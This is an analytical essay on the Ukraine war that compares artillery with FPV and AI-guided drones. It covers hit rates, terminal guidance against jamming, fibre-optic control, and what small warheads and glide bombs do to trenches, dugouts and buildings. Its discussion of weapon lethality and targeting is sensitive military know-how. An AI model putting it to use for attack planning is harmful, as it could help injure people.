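Guns have their clearest advantage when drones cannot fly or see. FPVs do not work in bad weather, Watling writes, and strong wind sharply reduces how long reconnaissance drones can stay up. A gun crew that has already measured the range to a trench can hit the same area in fog as on a clear day. This matters a great deal to a defender because Russian groups often wait for bad weather to advance, when an army that relies on drones alone is weakest.

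The advantage is smaller for guided shells. A drone or a soldier on the ground has to point a laser at the target, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans note that low cloud caused trouble for Russia's laser-guided rounds. In bad weather, then, a gun is reliable mainly for firing unguided shells at a place the crew has already located, such as a trench, rather than at a squad that moved an hour ago.

Heavy jamming also affects drones and artillery differently. It cuts the links of radio-controlled FPVs but does not stop shells. Onboard guidance can steer an FPV if the link breaks near the target, but it cannot replace the pilot's view for a whole flight.

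Artillery also reaches its target faster. An FPV flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover ten kilometres, while a shell takes well under a minute. Small Wars Journal's *Small Drones, Big Limits* (2025), by the retired US Army pilot Crispin Burke, makes speed a central objection to relying on small drones. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak former officer who flew FPVs in Ukraine, compares them unfavourably with mortars. If Russian infantry are about to reach a trench, a few minutes may decide whether its defenders survive. The difference is smaller when FPVs are already circling overhead, as when crews use them to pin a garrison.

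A howitzer crew can also match the ammunition to the target, firing cluster shells at infantry in the open, high explosive at a fighting position and a guided round at a single bunker. A drone crew can fit different warheads too, but only those the aircraft can lift.

### Guns now have to hide

Supporters of the first view reply that all this assumes the gun survives long enough to fire. Petrov's *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* reports that Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, appealed for newer ammunition, saying that older 155-millimetre shells such as the M107 lack the range to be fired from outside the drones' "kill zones". Watling estimates that Ukraine's drones threaten Russian forces across a belt of about 30 kilometres. Russia has used Lancets to hunt Ukrainian guns at similar and longer distances.

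Ukrainian crews now dig their guns into tree lines behind mesh screens and position them singly instead of in batteries. They check for drones before firing and very rarely fire more than ten rounds per mission. Ground robots deliver the ammunition, which crews keep away from the gun. These practices sacrifice some of the speed that makes artillery attractive and rule out the long barrages that armies once used to keep a whole trench system under fire.

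Watling nevertheless found that guns protected in this way can be highly survivable. Ukrainian analysts told him that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggested, because crews recovered and repaired many of the damaged ones.

That finding dates from 2025, and Ukraine has since targeted the weakness it identified. In June 2026 Fedorov announced that a new munition designed to wreck gun barrels had destroyed 250 Russian artillery systems in two nights, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine found Russian artillery’s weak spot and destroyed 250 systems*. If that total is right and Ukraine can repeat it, guns have become much more vulnerable than Watling thought. But the minister is the only source for the total, and earlier Ukrainian counts of destroyed guns were about double the true number.

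Russia aimed nearly three-quarters of its recorded Lancet strikes in 2024 at Ukrainian artillery, which is evidence that the guns still mattered. Drone crews have to hide for the same reasons as gun crews. They must stay still while flying their drones, and a reconnaissance team can have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment to move. Attacks on pilots have pushed them back from the front, so most FPV kills now happen within three kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions. Watling thinks Ukraine's heavy reliance on drones has made this worse, because Russia could concentrate on countering one kind of weapon. Countering drones is harder for an enemy that must also protect itself from shells.

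### What other armies can take from Ukraine

Burke argues that small drones owe much of their success to conditions that American troops might not face. Neither Russia nor Ukraine controls the air, so drones do work that an American commander would give to aircraft with far heavier bombs. Ukraine was also short of shells and howitzers. Its drone pilots are flying over their own country along a slow-moving front, so they can navigate from memory or with a paper map if the drone has no satellite navigation. An advancing army would lack that familiarity.

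A force moving 20 kilometres a day would also have to take its drone organisation with it, setting up relay stations, workshops and warhead stores again and again. Ukraine delivered more than 1.3 million drones to its troops in 2024, but it did so along established routes to crews who often stay in one area for months. Watling observes that attackers in Ukraine already tend to outrun their supplies. Guns need supplies too, and shells are heavy, so this difficulty does not automatically favour artillery.

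The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh is a partial test of this argument, since the front moved a long way. Azerbaijan's drones and loitering munitions did great damage, but Burke points out that it used many of them to destroy air defences, which let crewed aircraft attack freely. Armenia's air defences were obsolete, so a stronger opponent might have held out longer. Even so, Azerbaijan's gains again depended on heavier weapons as well as loitering munitions.

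Drones are one of the reasons the front is static, but Burke treats the static front as a condition that happened to suit them. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe a deadlock in which each side can strike anything that tries to advance, and Russian theorists have not agreed on a way out of it. Two well-equipped armies elsewhere might start a war of movement and end up in trenches for the same reason. Control of the air might prevent that, but no army can be sure of winning it against Russia or China.

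Much depends on what an army is preparing to do. Watling doubts that NATO forces getting ready to retake lost territory should copy Ukrainian units whose task is to wear down an attacker from fixed positions. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, told Forces News that drones do not replace high-end weapons but are increasingly needed to get those weapons through to their targets. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans add that Russian planners expect a war with NATO to be decided early, which favours smaller numbers of more reliable missiles. Their reasoning is about long-range strikes, however, and applies much less to infantry in trenches.

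A country that plans to defend a long land border without control of the air can probably copy much of Ukraine's approach, including its use of drones. For an army that has to attack dug-in troops, the closest evidence comes from Watling's small group of assault units, which still wanted howitzers and tanks.

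## How often the munitions reach their targets and what onboard guidance adds

Comparing drones with shells depends on how many drones reach their targets. Published hit rates for small attack drones range from about 10 percent to about 80 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted. A commander who requested a strike would count a drone grounded by a faulty receiver as a failure, but it would not appear in a tally of flights. Claims about onboard guidance are hard to compare for the same reason.

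### One team's record

The most detailed public record comes from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months with an FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that the team hit its intended target on 43 percent of sorties. He counted a hit only if the drone flew all the way, found the right target and struck it, and the charge exploded.

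That figure leaves out requests the team turned down because of weather, technical faults or jamming. Counting those as failures lowers the hit rate to between 20 and 30 percent. The two figures imply that the team declined at least three requests in ten, and possibly just over half.

Enemy jamming caused 31 percent of the team's sorties to fail. Another 3 percent failed because Ukrainian units switched on their own jammers without warning, and at least 3 percent because another drone was using the same frequency. In about 10 percent, the drone hit the target but the charge did not go off. If these categories don't overlap, they and the hits add up to about 90 percent. The remaining tenth includes all other failures, such as dead batteries and pilots who missed or flew into trees and power lines, so jamming stopped roughly three times as many of the team's drones as all of those causes together.

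Some of the jamming losses were avoidable. Jajcay writes that his command occasionally insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly running. A more cautious command would have had a better hit rate per sortie without hitting more targets. A quarter of the drones also had a fault that stopped them from taking off, which crews usually discovered while preparing them for launch.

Jajcay also complains that most FPV sorties struck targets that a mortar or a bomber drone had already hit successfully. Fewer than 10% achieved something that only an FPV could do. He partly blames commanders, who used FPVs because they were available.

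A sortie cost about $500 in materiel, whereas a mortar shell or a munition dropped from a reusable drone cost less than $100. At a 43 percent hit rate, each hit cost about $1,160, enough to buy at least eleven mortar shells. Eleven shells would probably do more harm than a single hit to men in the open, but they could easily all miss a trench a metre wide. Jajcay gives no hit rate for mortars, so he compares only prices per shot.

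The FPVs were also slow and often unavailable. In good conditions, a strike came about 15 minutes after it was requested, while a trained mortar crew needed less than five. Few of the drones could see at night, and winter nights there last 14 hours. The team sometimes waited half an hour for a free frequency. Jajcay cannot remember striking anything beyond mortar range.

He would advise NATO armies to fund mortars first and to buy better loitering munitions, such as the Switchblade, for the rare jobs that need a precise strike. His criticism therefore applies to cheap FPVs, not to guided munitions in general. His evidence also comes from one team in one of the hardest sectors of the front, and he does not publish the number of sorties used to calculate the percentages.

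Pilots tended to lose the radio signal near the ground, so they sometimes had to aim from higher up and let momentum carry the munition the rest of the way. Jajcay found that this made them much less precise against a doorway, a window or a basement entrance. His 43 percent rate covers targets of every kind, so the rate against dugout entrances was probably lower.

### Other counts from the same period

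Watling and Reynolds found that 20 to 40 percent of FPV drones reached their targets. Jajcay's team had a success rate per sortie slightly above that range. Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, gives lower figures for ordinary crews. Operators told her that small, cheap FPVs usually succeed on only 10 to 15 percent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30 to 50 percent.

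| Share that succeeded | Out of what | Who was flying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | Sorties flown | One team in the Donbas | Jajcay |
| 20–30% | Requests, including declined ones | The same team | Jajcay |
| 20–40% | FPV drones; success means arriving | Ukrainian units, winter 2024–25 | Watling and Reynolds |
| 10–15% | Missions | Ordinary FPV crews | CSIS |
| 30–50% | Missions | Highly skilled pilots | CSIS |
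| 70–80% | "Target engagement", not defined further | Crews with terminal guidance | CSIS |

National totals allow a rough check on all but the last row. Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 successful strikes by FPVs and bomber drones in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output of FPV drones at 4.5 million a year by 2025, so the strikes equal 18 percent of output. But many of those drones were still in storage or had broken before launch. Molloy puts use at a little over 200,000 drones a month, which would make the rate about 34 percent.

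Neither result is a true hit rate, because a bomber drone can return and strike again, which inflates the total, and hits that nobody filmed are missing from it. Both results still fall within the range that crews reported for piloted drones. If onboard guidance was achieving hit rates of 70 to 80 percent in 2025, too few drones had it to raise the national average close to that level.

### Following a patch of the picture

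Terminal guidance starts when the operator marks a target in the video. The software stores what the marked patch looks like. In each new frame, it searches the same part of the picture for the closest match, measures how far the match has drifted from where it should be, and corrects the drone's course, repeating this many times a second until impact. In the module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS, one algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

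Terminal guidance runs on a small computer inside the drone, so jamming the radio no longer stops the attack. If the link is lost, the operator can't call the attack off either. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can mark the target before the drone enters that area and let the software fly it the rest of the way. Even without jamming, the software helps when the signal drops near the ground, a problem Jajcay's team had, and it avoids the delay between camera and pilot, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds.

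Target recognition, by contrast, uses a program trained on large numbers of labelled pictures to search the whole image for anything that resembles the categories it has learned. It can therefore point out a target that the pilot has missed. It can also help a drone find its target again after losing sight of it. Simple tracking does this badly because it has nothing to follow once the image stops matching the stored patch. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module recognises infantry and civilian cars as well as tanks and artillery, and that it locks on from a kilometre away.

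Recognition software can label a bush as a soldier or miss a real one, while tracking software can shift from the target to something beside it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### Why a soldier is a harder target than a vehicle

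Size accounts for much of the difference between tanks and soldiers as targets. At 250 metres, a simple camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view covers a strip 500 metres across. A seven-metre tank spans about nine pixels in that image, and a man's shoulders span less than one. At 50 metres the tank spans 45 pixels and the shoulders about three. A sharper camera or a zoom lens increases both numbers, but the tank still spans about fourteen times as many pixels as the man.

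This weakens terminal guidance where jamming makes it most useful. If a jammer takes effect at 250 metres, the pilot has to mark the target from farther away, when the soldier may be too small to see. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

People also change shape, so a soldier who crouches or steps behind a log no longer looks like the image patch the software stored. Camouflage makes the patch resemble its surroundings, so several places in the next frame may match it about equally well. Netting or the side of a trench also makes a person harder to recognize by hiding the head and limbs that distinguish a person from a sack. An antenna, by contrast, has straight edges and often stands clear of the ground around it.

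The operator could mark the position instead of the man. A dugout entrance does not move, but from a distance it is a small dark shape in ground full of shadows. A trench is easier to see, but one stretch looks much like the next, so a tracker could drift several metres along it while still finding a good match.

Accuracy matters more against a trench, where a small warhead's effect depends heavily on exactly where it hits. CSIS reports a precision of roughly 90 centimetres for ZIR's module. That is ample against a tank but, like the Warmate's 1.5 metres, too coarse to hit a metre-wide trench reliably. Operators told CSIS that they expect current systems to strike within a "reasonable" radius, close enough to hit a tank or a trench but not a chosen point on it.

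### CSIS and the weapons officer

The strongest published claim for terminal guidance also comes from the March 2025 CSIS report, which states that autonomous navigation (here including terminal guidance) raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these figures, though some of them sell the product. The figures are a shared estimate rather than a measurement, since CSIS does not publish launch records or the number of flights.

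Five months later, a weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment gave Watling nearly the opposite assessment, saying that his pilots would never use pixel lock if they could keep the video feed, because except against certain kinds of target "it leads to a massive reduction in effectiveness". According to Watling, Ukrainian operators generally thought that pixel lock helps against air-defence systems, enemy drones and jammers' antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. For other targets they preferred analogue video and a human pilot.

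The officer was talking about flights with working video. CSIS's starting figure of 10 to 20 percent covers missions in general, many of which fail because the video or control link stops working. Software can therefore perform worse than a pilot with working video but still far better than a pilot without it.

Jajcay's team, for example, hit on about 62 percent of the sorties that enemy jamming did not bring down. Suppose that software hits 40 percent of the time (an invented figure), whether or not anyone is jamming. With 31 percent of flights jammed, pilots alone would hit on 43 percent of all flights and software alone on 40 percent, so the officer's pilots would be right to leave the software off. Using it only on the jammed flights would raise the hit rate to about 55 percent. If jamming affected 60 percent of flights, pilots alone would hit on only 25 percent, well below the software's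 40 percent.

The 55 percent is optimistic because the pilot has to mark the target before the link fails. If jamming starts earlier, the software has no target to follow. One system that CSIS describes can hold the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, but the pilot can't choose a target until the video returns on the other side.

The users also differ. CSIS's figures describe ordinary crews getting help with a difficult skill. The highly skilled pilots in the same report already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, so a rise to 70 or 80 percent would multiply their hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. The officer's pilots are presumably in this highly skilled group, and they have the most to lose by handing over control in the last few seconds.

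The two accounts nearly agree on targets. CSIS reports that VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, works best against large, valuable targets such as tanks and artillery. The officer makes an exception for objects with a regular outline. Neither names infantry in trenches as a target the software handles well.

CSIS does not explain whether its 70 to 80 percent hit rate is a share of all drones launched or only of those that got close enough to lock on. This difference could account for most of the gain from guidance. If 60 of every 100 drones launched get close enough and 75 percent of those hit, there are 45 hits per 100 launches, about what Jajcay's team achieved without guidance.

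His figures also suggest a limit to how much guidance could help by overcoming jamming. If every sortie lost to enemy jamming had hit instead, his team's rate would have been 74 percent. To reach CSIS's range, software would have to succeed on nearly all the jammed flights or do better than the pilots on the others, and it could not prevent failures caused by dud warheads.

A rate of 70 to 80 percent is believable for vehicles and guns if crews count only attacks that reached lock-on, but it is probably much too high as a share of all launches against dug-in infantry. The officer's warning is the better guide when a skilled pilot has a clear picture of a dugout entrance, though it is one man's view and Watling reports no numbers to support it.

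### How many drones for one hit

If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate. That is five to ten drones at a hit rate of 10 to 20 percent, and about 1.3 to 1.4 at 70 to 80 percent. CSIS's statement that one or two drones can often do what previously took eight or nine fits this arithmetic, since eight or nine corresponds to a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent. This agreement doesn't confirm either the hit rates or CSIS's statement.

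A commander has to set aside more drones than the average number used per hit. To be 90 percent sure of at least one hit, a crew needs 15 drones at a 15 percent hit rate, five at Jajcay's 43 percent, and two at 75 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, because the jammer that stopped the first drone will probably stop the second, and fog grounds all of them. Suppose half the positions on a front have good jammers and a 5 percent hit rate, while the other half have poor ones and a 25 percent hit rate. From the overall rate of 15 percent, a crew would expect to use about seven drones per hit. But the well-protected positions need an average of 20 each and the others need four, so a crew that has to hit every position will use an average of 12 per position. An earlier attempt can also help a later one, as when the first explosion tears away the netting and the second pilot can see in.

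Armies buy these modules despite the doubts because a small rise in the hit rate covers their price. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, which adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a $500 sortie. Starting from 43 percent, the hit rate has to rise only to between 47 and 52 percent for the module to pay for itself.

### The record up to late 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI-guided drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on short-range frontline drones. He said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a target, and the software had trouble following anything that moved. This is fairly strong evidence about that period, because manufacturers have little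 reason to criticize their own products.

Much of it is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces began fitting AI guidance to FPV quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Axe thinks this has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. His main evidence is a campaign that began in spring 2026 against Russian supply convoys in an area extending about 150 miles behind the front. Trucks and vans on a road are close to the ideal target for this software, so the campaign is little evidence of how well it works against trenches.

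By the end of October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's AI-guided drone, and Russia was using AI-enabled drones too, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The technology is no longer experimental, but nobody has published what share of all FPV drones carry it. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI in Ukraine as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person decides whether to attack.

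Recognition also seems to have improved. *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a Radio Svoboda report (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026), quotes a speaker who says that the AI can see a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot may not see it at all. In 2025 the manufacturer said that FPV cameras failed at half that distance, though the quotation does not specify the kind of target. The Fourth Law, describing its system to WhoWhatWhy in 2025, gave the example of telling a truck from a decoy and a tank.

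Most figures for results are second-hand or come from people with something to sell. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He can't have meant the hit rate, because a rate that starts at 10 percent can rise only tenfold. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, cites a lower figure from Forces News, that AI-assisted targeting can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. A fourfold rise in hit rate is possible for a novice who hits 15 percent of the time, but it would have put Jajcay's team above 100 percent. Litnarovych's article mentions locking onto personnel as well as vehicles but gives no separate result for personnel.

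Reports from units are more useful, though they describe single attacks. A press feature reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes a Ukrainian crew's 2025 attack on a building used by Russian soldiers. After piloted drones missed the building, the crew sent a Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter, and its operator handed over control for the dive. The signal then failed, but the Bumblebee continued and exploded against an outside wall while another drone filmed it. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside, though one crew member expected the Russians to move.

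The Bumblebee's terminal guidance worked as intended against a building that was a fortified position of a sort. But a building is as large as several trucks and stands above the ground. The software only had to hit the wall, whereas a pilot attacking the soldiers inside would have aimed for a window.

Trends along the whole front don't isolate the effect of guidance. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a speaker attributes Ukraine's better recent results partly to improved use of drones, but much more to combining drones with infantry and artillery.

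### Fibre-optic control as another answer to jamming

Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones while they waited for the software to mature. The Institute for the Study of War says wire-guided weapons are decades old, and attributes the drones' success partly to their simple technology, which made them easy to produce in quantity. Jamming does not affect them, and crews no longer have to wait for a free frequency. Jajcay adds that the drones save battery power by carrying no radio transmitter, so they can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle.

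In attacks on dugouts, a fibre-optic cable lets the pilot see the target all the way in, so he can tell an occupied entrance from an abandoned one, change his mind at the last moment, or turn a corner once inside. Terminal guidance only keeps the drone steering towards something the pilot had to choose from further away. The weapons officer who spoke to Watling objected to using pixel lock when the video feed holds, which it always does with an intact cable.

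Besides adding weight, the cable restricts how the drone can fly. Jajcay, who never flew a fibre-optic drone himself, reports that it cannot easily circle a target or double back because it may tangle the cable, and that several operators he spoke to resisted using them. Snagging must be a particular danger around a shelled trench, where fallen trees and torn wire are common. Watling notes that the enemy can still detect and strike pilots who use fibre-optic drones.

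In 2025, a fibre-optic drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as the radio version. If the cost of the whole sortie doubles, the hit rate must also double for fibre to match radio's cost per hit. A team that hits 43 percent of the time with radio drones would need 86 percent with fibre, which is implausible, while a team at 15 percent would need only 30. Where jamming stops every radio-controlled drone, the comparison no longer matters. Neither Jajcay nor the Institute for the Study of War gives a hit rate for fibre-optic drones, so nobody outside the armies can check whether they hit often enough to make up for their higher cost.

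Fibre-optic control therefore suits skilled pilots who need to fly inside a position, while terminal guidance suits less skilled pilots attacking large targets in the open. An army can buy both, and guidance costs much less per drone than fibre.

### A trial that would settle the matter

Existing figures compare different crews attacking different targets on different days. A fair trial would use the same crews and randomly assign them, before each launch, to control the munition by radio alone, by radio with terminal guidance, or by fibre-optic cable. Ukraine or a NATO army could run it on a training range, with dummies in real trenches and dugouts. All three methods would perform better there than in combat because nobody would be shooting at the crews, but the improvement would probably be about the same for each.

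The targets would have to include dummies in the open, dummies in an uncovered trench, and the entrance to a roofed dugout, with separate results for each. The organisers would switch jammers on for half the flights without telling the crews. They would count every mission requested, including those declined or lost to a faulty drone, and record how many drones got close enough to lock on. Reviewers who did not know which method a crew had used would judge each hit from the craters and the positions of the dummies. They would need to distinguish a munition that entered the shelter from one that burst on the bank, because "within a reasonable radius" covers both.

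The trial would not have to be large. About 135 flights with each method would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 43 percent to 60. Testing three methods against three kinds of target, with and without jamming, would take roughly 2,400 drones, fewer than Ukrainian forces used in nine hours at the rate Molloy gives for 2025.

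## What small warheads do to trenches, dugouts and buildings

Even a perfectly accurate munition can fail against a dugout if its warhead is too small. Infantry loitering munitions and FPV drones carry warheads weighing between 150 grams and a few kilograms. Much of the argument over their value depends on how much damage warheads this small can do to earth, timber and brick.

### Weapon, warhead and explosive filling

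Articles about these munitions mix up the weights of the whole munition, the warhead and the explosive filling. The weight of the whole munition includes the wings or rotors, motor, battery and camera as well as the warhead. The warhead is the part that does the damage, and its weight includes both the explosive filling and the casing.

AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade® 600*, gives 33 pounds (15 kilograms) as the weight of the whole munition, which is larger than the Switchblade 300, so the warhead must be a good deal lighter. Forecast International's *Ukraine War Highlights New Role for Loitering Munitions* lists about 33 pounds as the Switchblade 600's "payload" and compares it with about 95 pounds for an M107 artillery shell. The shell's figure is also a total weight, but nearly all of a shell is warhead, because its steel body breaks up into the fragments. The gap is therefore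 wider than the article's ratio of about three to one suggests, which strengthens its conclusion that loitering munitions complement artillery.

Defense-Aerospace's *Rafael Introduces L-SPIKE 4X High-Speed Loitering Munition* makes the same mistake with a smaller weapon, the upgraded Firefly, now called the L-Spike 1X. It lists a warhead of around 2.2 kilograms, but according to Roukoz (2026), in *Singapore Airshow 2026*, that is the weight of the entire munition, and the warhead weighs 0.4 kilograms. Globes' *Rafael unveils new SPIKE missile* (2025) puts the warhead at 420 grams, so the listed figure is more than five times too high.

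Figures for IAI's Rotem also differ, though here the sources may be describing different versions. Valpolini's *New loitering munitions from IAI* describes a 5.8-kilogram aircraft whose 1.2-kilogram warhead capsule holds two M67 hand grenades, which together contain less than 400 grams of explosive. DSIAC's *IAI's Rotem Tactical Multirotor UAS with Warhead* describes a 4.5-kilogram aircraft with a one-pound warhead.

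The Lanius, a racing quadcopter adapted by the Israeli firm Elbit, is smaller still. Lappin reports a payload of 150 grams in *Elbit launches Lanius search-and-attack quadcopter*. The FAB-500, a Soviet-designed aircraft bomb that Russia turns into a glide bomb by adding wings and guidance, is at the other extreme. RBC-Ukraine's *What is FAB-500?* gives its explosive filling as 200 to 250 kilograms.

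| Weapon | Whole weapon | Warhead | Explosive filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanius | 1.25 kg | 0.15 kg (payload) | Less than 0.15 kg |
| L-Spike 1X (upgraded Firefly) | 2.2 kg | 0.4–0.42 kg | Less than the warhead |
| Rotem, 5.8 kg version | 5.8 kg | 1.2 kg | Under 0.4 kg |
| FPV drone | Varies | Usually up to about 1.5 kg | Varies |
| Green Dragon (IAI, winged) | 15 kg | 2.5 kg | Less than the warhead |
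| Lancet | About 12 kg | About 3–5 kg, depending on version | Less than the warhead |
| M107 155 mm shell | 43 kg | Nearly all of it | About 7 kg |
| FAB-500 bomb | About 500 kg, before the wing kit | Nearly all of it | 200–250 kg |

The warhead makes up 12 to 21 percent of the weight of the four Israeli types in the table. If the Switchblade 600's warhead made up twice the highest of those shares, it would weigh about six kilograms. The explosive filling of an M107 shell weighs more than four times as much as a whole 1.5-kilogram FPV warhead, and the FAB-500 contains roughly 30 times as much explosive as the M107.

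The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure increases with the cube root of the charge, so eight times as much explosive reaches only twice as far. By that rule, the bomb's blast reaches a little over three times as far as the shell's. This favours small guided warheads against exposed people, because exploding several metres closer can make up for a large difference in weight, but getting closer helps much less when there is a roof in between.

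### In the open, in a trench and under a roof

Fragments are the main danger to someone in the open. The blast from a grenade-sized charge fades within a few metres, but its fragments can wound people much farther away. They spread out as they fly, so a man ten metres from the explosion faces about a quarter as many per square metre as a man five metres away. The L-Spike 1X's warhead throws fragments in every direction. Roukoz lists people, weapon crews, light vehicles and command posts among its targets, but not bunkers.

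Counting only deaths would understate what a small warhead does to exposed troops. A soldier wounded by fragments is out of the fight, at least for a while, and his comrades may have to expose themselves to move him. Where evacuation takes half a day, wounds that a surgeon could easily treat can become fatal.

An uncovered trench protects soldiers from a warhead that explodes outside it, but if the warhead explodes on the trench floor, the walls reflect the blast back at them. The next bend stops most of the fragments. A half-kilogram warhead may therefore kill or wound everyone in one short stretch and leave soldiers around the corner unhurt, so attacking a long trench this way takes many munitions.

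The same warhead loses most of its effect against troops under a roof of timber and packed earth. The soil stops the fragments, and half a metre of it weighs 800 to 900 kilograms per square metre. The blast from a small charge pushes hard, but so briefly that it barely moves that much weight. A larger charge pushes harder and for longer, which is one reason a heavy shell can bring down a roof that several small warheads only dent. Repeated hits on one spot may gradually strip the earth away, but the attacker then uses several munitions just to expose the timber.

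A munition is far more dangerous if it explodes inside a shelter. In a 1996 study, Leibovici and colleagues compared bombings in the open with bombings inside buses. In the open, 8 percent of the casualties died, compared with 49 percent in the buses. These percentages do not apply directly to dugouts, which have thick earth walls and hold fewer people, and the bombs are also different. But hard surfaces in a dugout also reflect blast, and nobody inside can be very far from the explosion.

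A 400-gram warhead might do almost nothing to a dugout's occupants if it explodes on the roof, but kill most of them if it explodes beside them. A hit rate that counts both as hits is a poor measure of the warhead's value against covered troops.

### Buildings

A building usually has more openings than a dugout. Lappin reports that the Lanius can fly indoors and search for people room by room until its seven-minute battery runs out. Interior walls stop many of the fragments from such a small charge, so the explosion mostly affects the room where it happens.

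A warhead of about a kilogram that explodes outside a building breaks windows and may make a hole in a thin wall. It can also knock pieces off the inner face of a brick wall without going through. Flying glass and masonry injure people who were sheltered from the warhead's own fragments. But a warhead this small rarely brings down a solid brick or concrete building, and troops who expect an attack tend to live in the basement, with at least one floor above them.

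Heavy bombs can destroy the whole structure. In Kharkiv, glide bombs reduced buildings to rubble and denied the defenders cover, according to *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine* (Zanier and Anderson, 2025). A collapse can bury people in a basement who would have survived the blast. Rubble also gives good cover to whoever arrives next, so flattening a building does not determine who controls the site.

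### What Ukrainian officers say about hard targets

These effects help explain why the planners Watling interviewed want laser-guided shells for hard targets such as dug-in drone crews. A drone big enough to destroy such targets would be costly and easy to intercept.

Watling describes "powered bombs", which are larger one-way drones that navigate to a target without a pilot. Ukrainian units thought they had a low success rate, were easy to intercept and, despite their size, rarely carried a large enough payload to destroy many kinds of target decisively. The units still found them useful for making the enemy reveal air defences and use up interceptors, though this does not destroy bunkers.

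Watling is less clear about ordinary covered positions. He writes that troops can easily protect a position from FPVs, which he lists as one of the weapon's weaknesses. Yet he also describes Ukrainian units striking fighting positions with FPVs and bomber drones before an assault, using special warheads where the enemy has overhead cover. Because armies make warheads specifically for use against covered positions, weight alone does not determine a warhead's effect. Watling gives no figures for how often these warheads work.

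The rest of his account suggests that many defenders survive the drones. Artillery still has to suppress the positions during the assault. Infantry then clear the trench methodically, with one man covering the way ahead, a second throwing grenades and a third watching the sky. Each carries four to six grenades. Commanders would hardly risk tanks and armoured carriers to support the clearance if they expected the drones to have emptied the trench, although careful troops would check even an empty one.

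### Glide bombs against fortifications

A bomb has enough explosive to make up for a near miss. An American 227-kilogram bomb with 89 kilograms of explosive digs a crater about five to eleven metres across, depending on the ground and how the bomb lands. A FAB-500 has more than twice as much explosive, so it can miss a dugout by several metres and still collapse it or bury the people inside. RBC-Ukraine reports that one older version of the FAB-500 has a thick casing to penetrate fortifications.

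By early 2025 Russia was dropping about 3,500 glide bombs a month, mostly on stationary targets. Zanier and Anderson, Italian and American air force officers at NATO's air power centre, think the bombs have had more effect on the battlefield than almost any other Russian weapon. They call the systematic destruction of Ukrainian fortifications a key factor in Russia's capture of Avdiivka in February 2024.

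The Ukrainian Sahaidachnyi Security Center, though, attributes the fall of well-sited and heavily fortified positions at Avdiivka to a combination of FPVs, bomber drones, drone-guided artillery and glide bombs, in a brief on fortification published by the Estonian think tank ICDS in September 2025. These weapons struck supply routes as well as dugouts until relieving the garrison became impossible. Air force officers have an obvious reason to emphasize the bombs, and nobody has worked out how much each weapon contributed. Still, only the bombs could regularly destroy a deep shelter with one hit.

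Glide bombs are also cheap for the amount of explosive they carry. Zanier and Anderson put the wing-and-guidance kit at about $20,000, the price of 40 FPV sorties at Jajcay's figure of $500 each. Forty FPVs with 1.5-kilogram warheads carry 60 kilograms in total, casings included, while one FAB-500 carries 200 to 250 kilograms of explosive alone. This comparison leaves out the cost of the bomb itself, which Russia already had in storage, and of the aircraft, which is very expensive to lose. It also leaves out accuracy and the ability of 40 drones to attack 40 different places.

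Accuracy has become the bombs' main problem. They depend on satellite navigation, and when Ukrainian jammers block the signal, the backup system's error grows during the long glide. Zanier and Anderson think that jamming, dispersal and concealment were steadily reducing the bombs' effect by 2025. A bomb that misses by 50 metres may still hit part of a strongpoint for a hundred men, but it will probably do little to two men under a good roof.

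### How positions have changed since 2023

Until about mid-2023, Ukraine mostly built large, Soviet-style strongpoints to withstand massed artillery and armoured assaults. By 2025, ICDS was recommending that positions for 30 to 100 or more soldiers be replaced with individual fighting positions and networks of small positions, typically for three to eight soldiers. Watling describes infantry digging roofed posts for two or three soldiers among the trees.

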